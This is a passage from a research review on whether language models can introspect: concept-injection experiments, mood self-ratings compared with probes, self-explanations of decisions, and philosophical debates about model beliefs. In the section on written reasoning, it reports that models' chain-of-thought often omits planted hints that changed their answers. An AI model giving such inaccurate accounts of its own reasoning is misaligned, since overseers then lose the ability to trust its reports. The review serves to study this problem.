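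Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by making the model repeat one fixed sentence. After each repetition, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which a probe calculated from the model's hidden states as it wrote the sentence. The model tried to raise this score over 50 turns. Positive sentiment earned a high score in one condition, negative sentiment did in another, and scores were random in a third. Nobody who read the conversation could tell what the score measured, so a model that reliably raised it would have needed privileged access.

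In the sentiment test, the hidden states became more positive in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded negative sentiment. Aoki and colleagues tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families on three sets of sentences and found some statistically significant effects of the feedback, but these effects were small and inconsistent.

This is good evidence that the earlier success may have depended on visible cues, but weak evidence against introspection. A model might be able to observe a state that it can't control, just as a person can feel their heart racing without being able to slow it. The probes were also right only 73% of the time on average, so the scores were a rather poor signal for the models to learn from.

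Models can change their hidden states when a prompt tells them to. Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their hidden states represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. The models don't need privileged access to their own states to do this, because the prompt names the word, and Lindsey says that it may not involve introspection.

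### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment addresses the problem of visible cues by changing a model's hidden states while leaving the prompt the same. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's hidden state after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought, and added the vector to its hidden states while it processed the question and answered.

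A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. Of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at a suitable strength and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

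Most trials failed. A weak injection often had no effect, and a strong one could make the model ramble about the injected concept or write nonsense. In one case, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey designed the experiment around four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment addresses it |
|---|---|---|
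| Accuracy | The report is true | He compares the concept the model names with the one he injected |
| Grounding | The report depends causally on the state | He changes the state and checks whether the report changes |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output | The model has to report the injection before it mentions the concept |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state, instead of just translating the state into words | He asks whether there is an injected thought, and not only what it is about |

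Grounding is the same as causal dependence, and metacognitive representation is close to second-order computation. Internality overlaps with privileged access.

The last criterion matters because steering a model towards a word makes it more likely to say that word. If we steer a model towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most probable way to finish the sentence. Answering "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought requires an extra step, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and says he hasn't demonstrated a metacognitive representation.

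Injections could still be connected to the model's reports in a less obvious way, for example by making the model more inclined to say yes in general. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found that it did not say yes more often.

In another experiment, he asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own. Vectors for other words had less effect, and adding the vector after the answer didn't have a similar effect. The text was the same in every condition, so the model's verdict must have depended on its earlier hidden states. This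 is fairly strong evidence of privileged access, and it comes from a task that didn't mention injections. It doesn't establish second-order computation, since a mechanism that compares a word with what the model was about to say could produce the same verdicts.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion). Neither model reported an injected thought in trials without injections (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). With injections, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama reported an injected thought in at most 32% and named the right concept in at most 13%.

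When the models named a wrong concept, they often chose "apple", which accounted for 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Their other wrong guesses were also mostly concrete, common and pleasant words. If the models could partly observe the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Lindsey had also noticed that a version of Claude Opus 4 often guessed "apple" in false alarms, when no concept had been injected.

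Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They argue that the models name the right concept only because the injected vector makes its name more probable. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers put the concept's name in the model's previous turn, correct naming increased more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection just before the model started to answer, correct naming dropped sharply.

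Their controls also make the detection rates harder to interpret. In some layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a better setting, it reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of answers and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it still reported injected thoughts more often than either of these. An inclination to say yes therefore probably explains some of the reports, but not all.

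In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity to content in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected concepts only into the earlier part of the conversation. When the prompt included a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits if the concepts were equally common, so the model had a limited ability to identify them.

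Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design can't distinguish recognition of a concept from a simple increase in the probability of its name. That seems right, because later positions can still draw on the altered hidden states, which may make the name more probable even though nobody is steering the answer directly.

### Injected thoughts and suggestions in the prompt

Even if models reliably detect a change, they may not detect that someone has altered their hidden states. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection have an unusual hidden state, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding trials without an injection, in which the prompt began with "You are obsessed with X" and told the model to relate everything to X.

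The models first chose between two options, an injected thought or no injected thought. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reproduced Lindsey's pattern. They correctly detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often reported an injected thought when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with something. This result alone isn't strong evidence that the models can't observe their internal states, because they had no better option for describing such a prompt.

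When the researchers added a third option, manipulation through the text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. Llama was close to chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen3 tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention, even with two options.

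So these models' reports don't specifically track interventions on hidden states, but this doesn't settle whether the models introspect. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a model that does observe its own state might represent it correctly without knowing where it came from, just as a person can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or just thought of it. Passing the test wouldn't establish second-order computation either, because a simple detector could learn to recognise the marks that an injection leaves.

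Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because researchers outside Anthropic don't have access to the models' hidden states. The failure they found in other models limits what Lindsey's design can show, but it doesn't prove that Opus 4.1 would have made the same mistake.

### The mechanism behind the reports

If researchers can't tell an observer from a detector by its behaviour, they have to look at how the model produces its report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They used a separately trained approximation to divide the model's feed-forward layers into features, each responding to a particular pattern.

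Some features in later layers, called gates, make the answer "No" more likely and are active when nobody has injected a thought. An injection activates features in slightly earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can report the injected thought. When researchers reset the 200 strongest gate features to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate dropped from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they suppressed the gates without any injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25% of trials.

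This mechanism meets the conditions of causal dependence and privileged access, since the report depends on a change that doesn't appear in the text. It is also more complicated than a general tendency to say yes. A vector and its opposite both triggered a report in 23% of the pairs that the researchers built from concepts the model often detected, which could not happen if one direction in the hidden states controlled the answer.

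No part of the mechanism is clearly second-order computation. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and many respond to specific content, such as geological terms after an injection of "granite". Together they might work like a very large collection of rules, each with its own limit. Singh and colleagues describe the study as a first step towards the evidence they want, which seems fair.

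The study found that detecting and naming a concept mostly rely on different parts of the network, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's account. Resetting the gates reduced naming much less than detection, from 57.7% to 46.2% in a test that started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

It also shows that the reports depend on training. The base version of Gemma reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. Another model, OLMo 3.1, could tell the difference only after preference training, and not after training on example conversations. Training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's hidden states that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies having an injected thought may therefore still contain evidence of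 one.

Some denials may also occur because the model can't put the state into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied which representations a model can verbalise at all. Their question bears on accuracy, because a model can't accurately describe a state it has no way to express.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that leaves less room for vague answers. They gave a model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position of the injection or answer "none". The researchers read its choice from the logits for the first token of the answer, so it had no earlier output of its own to draw on.

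| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and the results varied a lot between them. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The 300 concepts used were the ones the models had located best in earlier trials, so the figures would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

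Zou and colleagues found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that influences whether the models report a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select which position they report. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different token, the models usually named that token's position instead, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. Resetting the middle heads to the values they have without an injection suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the position.

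The task therefore meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality. Zou and colleagues also argue that anomaly detection counts as introspection when a model detects a change in its own hidden states, provided that its report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their two groups of heads partly support this, since a separate step determines whether the model reports a position. But such a step could also be part of a detector that doesn't represent anything about the model's own processing, so it isn't enough to meet Singh and colleagues' stronger condition.

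Two controls help narrow down what kind of detector it is. When the concept's name was written in the prompt instead of injected, the model rarely named that position, so it wasn't just responding to an out-of-place concept. This partly answers the worry about suggestions in the prompt, although a single word is a much milder suggestion than an instruction to be obsessed. When random vectors of the same size were injected, the models located the injection less accurately than guessing would, so they weren't just detecting the size of a hidden state.

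A random vector alters the hidden state as much as a meaningful one does, so a state that represented "my processing has been altered" should respond to both. Lindsey had a similar result with Opus 4.1, which reported random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength. These models seem to detect certain kinds of change rather than alteration in general.

### States that arise in normal use

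Models don't encounter injected vectors in ordinary use, so it would be more informative to test their reports about states they acquired in the usual way. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with preferences learned in training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had a random weight for each of five attributes, such as price and noise. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

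The researchers then asked the model how much each attribute mattered to the character, and compared its answers with the weights implied by its own choices. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights closely (correlation 0.82), but its reports hardly matched them (0.25). Later in training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have inferred them from common sense, and it answered in a separate conversation that didn't include its earlier choices.

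Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded, which requires a report to share a cause with the behaviour it describes. To test for grounding, they studied 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, and estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to a model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This suggests that accurate reports do share a cause with the behaviour they describe.

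However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the late version of the original model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so the similarity might partly reflect some other difference between the two versions. The experiment also doesn't address second-order computation. A model could store the fact that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise and use it both to choose a washing machine and to answer the question, without observing how it makes the choice.

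Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report on states that occur with every token. Many current models contain groups of small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping asked the models questions such as which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Researchers can look up the right answer to such a question. One model had 256 experts per layer, so a guess would almost always be wrong. He reports that models can learn to answer these questions without losing other abilities.

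He compares this to proprioception, the sense of where our limbs are, and argues that models normally lack it because training never shows them their own internal states. He deliberately leaves second-order computation out of his definition because he thinks it would be as hard to establish here as in the debate about introspection. Privileged access is easier to check. A word such as "cat" may often go to the same expert, so a model could learn the usual answer without observing its internal states. Researchers could train a classifier on the text alone, as Singh and colleagues did, and see whether the model still does better than the classifier when a word goes to an expert that usually handles other words.

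## What models say about their moods and their reasons

Researchers can look up which expert handled the word "cat", but not whether a model is happy or why it recommended one flat over another. To judge what a model says about its moods and reasons, they need another way to measure the same thing. They have used probes for moods, and for reasons they have traced the model's computation or inferred the reasons from many of its decisions.

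### Asking a model how happy it is

Martorell and Bianchi's comparison of ratings and probes, described at the beginning, used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. Most topics were everyday ones, such as planning a move, but 40 were meant to bring out a particular state. Unlike the concepts that Lindsey injected, these states arose in ordinary conversation, so nobody knew in advance what the right report would be.

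After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, added a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" to the copy, and discarded the copy once they had the rating. The original conversation therefore contained no earlier ratings for the model to repeat.

They read each probe twice, first over the model's last reply before the question and then at the position where the rating begins. The table gives averages over the eight models. An association of 0.33 means that a rise of one standard deviation (SD) in the probe score goes with a rise of 0.33 SD in the rating, after removing any trend over the ten turns.

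| State | Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | Change in probe, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | Association before the question | Association after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interested | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focused | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsive | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

For three of the four states, the models' self-ratings and the probe readings moved in opposite directions as the conversations went on. For example, the models rated themselves happier while the happiness probe's readings moved towards sadness.

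The probes also explained little of the variation in the ratings. The averages given earlier, 2.0% before the question and 13.6% after it, are inflated because they cover only the pairings of model and state with a positive and statistically significant association. Across all 32 pairings, the averages were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

### A question that changes what it measures

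Martorell and Bianchi measured how far the question shifts the probed state by comparing the probe score at the start of the rating with the score at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the question shifted the probe scores towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. Even a question about how happy the user seemed shifted them in the same direction by nearly as much.

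Research on people has a similar problem. Martorell and Bianchi cite a finding that asking people to report an emotion can change their body's response to it, so the act of measuring can alter what is being measured.

The question also changed the order of the conversations' happiness scores. The score at the start of one reply had an average correlation of 0.58 with the score at the start of the next, so the state usually carried over from turn to turn. The score just after the question had a correlation of only 0.17 with that same next score. This makes the error harder to correct than a constant one. If the question had lowered every score by 3, we could add the 3 back, and the conversations would be in the right order even if we didn't.

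In steering experiments on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the happiness rating similarly depended on the model's state as it answered, and hardly at all on its state during the conversation. Steering the model towards happy instead of sad throughout the conversation and the question raised the rating by 0.46 points. Steering only from the question onwards raised it by 0.47, and steering only before the question changed it by −0.01. Interest and impulsivity followed the same pattern, but for focus, steering before the question had 29% of the full effect.

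The researchers also asked the question in the past tense, as how happy the model had felt while writing its last reply, but the link with the earlier probe score was hardly any stronger. For the other three states, it rose by 0.05 at most. A rating given at the end of a conversation is therefore poor evidence of the model's state during it. Reading a probe without asking the model anything avoids this problem, provided that the probe measures the state it is meant to measure.

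### Whether the probes are at fault

A weak association between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Martorell and Bianchi built each probe from replies that a model wrote under opposite instructions, for example to be sad or to be happy, so the probes might measure something other than the intended state. The researchers checked them in several ways:

- They steered pairs of replies in opposite directions along each probe and asked another model which reply sounded, for example, happier. It picked the intended one in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the state.
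- They told the models, in the middle of a conversation, to reply in the happiest or the saddest way possible, and then removed the instruction before reading the probe. The probe scores differed in the right direction in all 32 pairings, and the difference was significant in 31.
- They compared the score at the single position where a reply begins with the average score over the reply. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 pairings, but only moderate, with medians between 0.32 and 0.45.

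These checks are good evidence that the probes track how a model expresses itself. They can't rule out that the model has some other state that doesn't show in its tone but that its ratings accurately reflect. The probes may also not be specific to the model's own state, since researchers at Anthropic found in 2026 that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text.

The format of the question may also explain part of the shift. The model had to answer with only a number, and the instructions used to build the interest probe told the bored version of the model to keep its responses minimal. A model about to write a single digit may therefore score as bored on this probe, whatever its state was before. This would also explain why a question about length had the same effect as a question about mood.

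But the self-ratings have a fault that is visible without a probe. The researchers also asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive "the assistant" and the user seemed. A self-rating that reflects the model's own state should follow the rating of the assistant much more closely than the rating of the user. The association was 0.31 to 0.44 for the assistant and 0.27 to 0.38 for the user, and for focus it was higher for the user. Some overlap is natural, because a sad topic may affect both sides of a conversation, but the difference is very small.

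The ratings were also poor at distinguishing between states. A rating tracked its own probe best in 9 pairings, barely more than the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. The ratings were not a reliable readout of the directions the probes had found, either. Steering along the probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 pairings, but in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 7 of 20 random directions moved the happiness rating more than the happiness probe's direction did.

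Larger models distinguished somewhat better between themselves and the user, but their ratings were no more closely linked to the state before the question and no more specific to the right probe. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the same is true of the leading assistants.

### Ratings in welfare assessments

Model welfare researchers ask whether AI systems have states or interests that deserve moral consideration. Some developers now address this question in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Geiping, empirical work on this question relies mainly on self-reports. The welfare assessments in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which Martorell and Bianchi cite, include models' ratings of their own sentiment.

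Such ratings can be useful as a record of behaviour. If a model rated its situation 7 before further training and 3 afterwards, the training has changed something. But it may have changed only how the model answers this kind of question, and we can't tell from the ratings whether it changed anything else.

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make self-reports more informative. Models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and their developers may train them to claim or deny having any, so their reports are weak evidence either way. Perez and Long suggested training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, while limiting any training that favours particular answers about feelings. They hoped that a model would learn to consult its own states and would keep doing so on questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers could then check whether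 its reports stay consistent across contexts, whether similar models give similar reports, and whether measurements of hidden states support them. Martorell and Bianchi's study partly carries out this last check, on models without the special training.

The proposal depends on whether training models on questions with known answers improves their answers to questions without known answers. Geiping trained models on expert routing and similar facts, and they learned to answer most of the types of question he tried. The evidence for any wider effect is slight. On existing tests, the model trained on routing made fewer claims that only a human could truthfully make, and did slightly better on questions that require introspection about hypothetical sentences.

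Geiping also found that the reports follow the internal state only up to a point. When the computer processes several texts at once, tiny rounding differences sometimes send the same token in the same text to a different expert. In these near-ties between two experts, the model usually named one of the two but could only guess which had ranked first. And even if training made reports about experts perfectly accurate, we couldn't look up the right answer to confirm that it had done the same for reports about feelings.

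### Explaining how an answer came about

Explanations are easier to check than moods, at least where researchers can trace the computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

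The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. It could learn to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, and to add from predicting the right numbers. Nothing in this training would make the explanation match the calculation. The example shows that a fluent and mathematically sound explanation can be a false account of what the model did. It doesn't show how often this happens, and addition may be unusually hard to report on because few texts describe the method the model used.

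Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how accurately two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, could explain a large number of decisions. They fine-tuned the models on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later used with Qwen3. Macbeth, for example, chose between two flats. With a weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, a character preferred the option $o$ with the higher score:

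$$\mathrm{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −40, and ignore the other attributes. A small flat with high ceilings (0.9 for height and 0.2 for area) scores 54 − 8 = 46. A large flat with low ceilings (0.3 and 0.8) scores 18 − 32 = −14, so Macbeth takes the small flat.

After training each model on 50 choices per character, the researchers inferred the weights it was actually using from 50 new ones. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They also gave the models further training on accurate reports for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations:

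| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights reported by the original models and weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that the models weren't just guessing what people generally want in a flat, because the original models had the same general knowledge and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights. For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found when people describe their own decisions is about 0.80.

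A correlation of 0.5 means the weights in use account for about a quarter of the variation in the reported ones, and 0.75 means a little over half. Errors in the inferred weights probably lower these figures somewhat, since 50 choices don't determine five weights exactly. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

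In another experiment, the models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters without being trained on their preferences, for example which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports raised the correlation here too, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves a model's ability to explain its decisions in general. But this experiment didn't use random weights, so a model can use the same general knowledge about Valjean to choose his cereal and to describe his tastes. The training may mainly have taught it to express such knowledge in numbers.

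Even in the main experiment, a model may have recalled a stored fact instead of observing its decision, just as it might recall that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise. Singh and colleagues raise this objection, though they credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the objection themselves.

An accurate stored fact would be good enough for many purposes, but it would mislead us when something else affects a particular decision. For example, a remark in the prompt might make the model choose a flat with low ceilings. A model that observed its decision could report the remark's influence, while one that relied on the stored fact would repeat Macbeth's usual preference.

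### Written reasoning as a self-report

Researchers have tested the reasoning that models write before answering by putting remarks and other cues in the prompt. This reasoning is partly a tool, because the answer depends on it, but readers also treat it as an explanation of the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the factors that influenced the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, for example by ordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The cues drew the models towards wrong answers, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on one set of tasks. The cue almost never appeared in the written reasoning, which gave other grounds for the answer.

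Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. In one version, the prompt included a hint that a professor favoured a certain answer. When adding a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Written reasoning can therefore leave out something that determined the answer. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these studies test what models mention without being asked, so a model that leaves out the hint may still be able to report it. A model could also mention a hint without privileged access, since anyone who read the prompt could guess that a professor's opinion might affect the answer.

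Work from 2026 has found other weaknesses in self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi cite a study by Stefan Szeider in which models' self-reports changed with how the context framed a task, even though the state of the task stayed the same.

Developers could reward a model directly for reasoning that looks faithful, but many researchers consider this unsafe because it could teach the model to deceive. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training models to describe their internal processes might improve faithfulness without this risk. In Geiping's October 2026 results, however, training on internal facts left the models' faithfulness broadly unchanged. But identifying which expert handled a word is very different from explaining why the model chose one answer over another, so training on decision weights might still help.

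## Whether a model's answers amount to beliefs

Suppose a model does well on every kind of test. When asked whether Fincher directed Fight Club, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and states a confidence of 70%. It does the same when we reword the question, and both numbers change when we alter one of its hidden states. Whether the model believes to degree 0.7 that Fincher directed the film still depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

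Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational system that has them. It doesn't matter how the system works inside. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares this view with dispositionalism, which identifies a belief with tendencies to behave in certain ways. Some versions of dispositionalism, like interpretationism, make the conditions for having a belief publicly observable. Many dispositionalists add that we can't say which behaviour goes with a belief without mentioning desires. For example, a person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

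Representationalists say that a system has a belief only if something inside it reflects that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a sentence in an inner language of thought. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation.

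Deflationists question whether a language model has beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He has also described chat models' replies as role-play. On this view, the 0.70 and the "70%" are facts about text rather than about what the model believes.

### Four criteria for an internal belief

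*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what to look for inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation, and that people attributed beliefs to one another long before anybody could scan a brain. They look inside models for practical reasons. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can ask her to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it, but researchers can read and change all of its hidden states, which they can't do with a person.

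They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires of the internal state |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It separates true statements from false ones on subjects the model should know about |
| Coherence | It is the same for "the cup is right of the dog" and "the dog is left of the cup", the opposite for a negation, and also works for statements joined by "and" or "or" |
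| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people |
| Use | The model uses it to produce its output, as it would use a belief |

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

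Better data would help show whether a probe tracks truth, but researchers can test its accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Checking that the probe's outputs are coherent doesn't rule out these other properties either. If most Westerners believe a statement, most also reject its negation, so a probe that tracks their opinion could look perfectly coherent.

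There is weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed even between closely related sets, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a matter of convenience, because better tools might find a common pattern that a simple probe misses.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by steering, which means changing the representation and observing how the model's output changes. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it recommend something else. In practice, the results are hard to interpret because the effect of a belief depends on the system's aims. An honest adviser and a swindler both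 do better with true beliefs about the market, but they tell their clients different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein also reply to Shanahan. They argue that we can know a model was trained to predict sequences without knowing how it does so. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A model could likewise represent whether statements are true because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that belief is possible, which is all they claim.

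### Whether the outputs mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a more elaborate deflationary argument. Its two premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models have none of the right kind.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she meant. These intentions can be implicit, since a child can mean the animal without having a concept of meaning.

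They give several reasons for the second premise. The program that cuts text into tokens gives "bat" the same ID in both senses, and the network would process the IDs in the same way if they stood for pieces of protein. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to occur together. And because tokens are sampled at random, a model can contradict itself when asked the same question again, whereas a sincere speaker would vary only the wording.

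The point about "bat" is the weakest. It is true of the token's ID and embedding, but attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so the hidden state at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The point about training rests on inferring how a model works from what it was trained to do, which Herrmann and Levinstein criticise. Contradictions are common when a model lacks a fact, but a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials is about as consistent as a person would be.

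Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a better argument with a thought experiment about a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the outputs can't depend on what the words mean. The example shows that nothing in the weights alone ties "Fincher" to the man. One could object that texts about two different subject matters are very unlikely to have the same statistics, because what people write depends on what the world is like, but such a match is still possible.

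Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that what a model's words refer to may depend on facts outside the model, such as how people use those words. They describe a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model trained on human text might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

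Other philosophers think model outputs have meaning even if models have no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that a model's text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, much as a photocopy does, although they also raise a problem for this view. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that existing theories of human language already cover chatbots, since what people say can also differ from what they have in mind.

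Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers give model outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as we might with a sentence that an ant happened to trace in the sand. This pretence can still be a good way to learn things. But if they are right, a model's statement "I am 70% confident" reports nothing, even if the figure turns out to be accurate.

A dog can believe there is food in its bowl without producing any meaningful words, so showing that a model's outputs lack meaning would not show that it lacks beliefs. The deflationary case against belief therefore rests on the second premise, particularly the claim that a model's internal states concern only tokens. Probes and interventions can test this claim because it is about mechanism.

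The three positions treat the same readings differently:

| Position | What a token probability is evidence of | What a self-report is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | One of many tendencies to act, which together may fit a belief | The same, and a convenient measure of the belief if it predicts the model's other behaviour |
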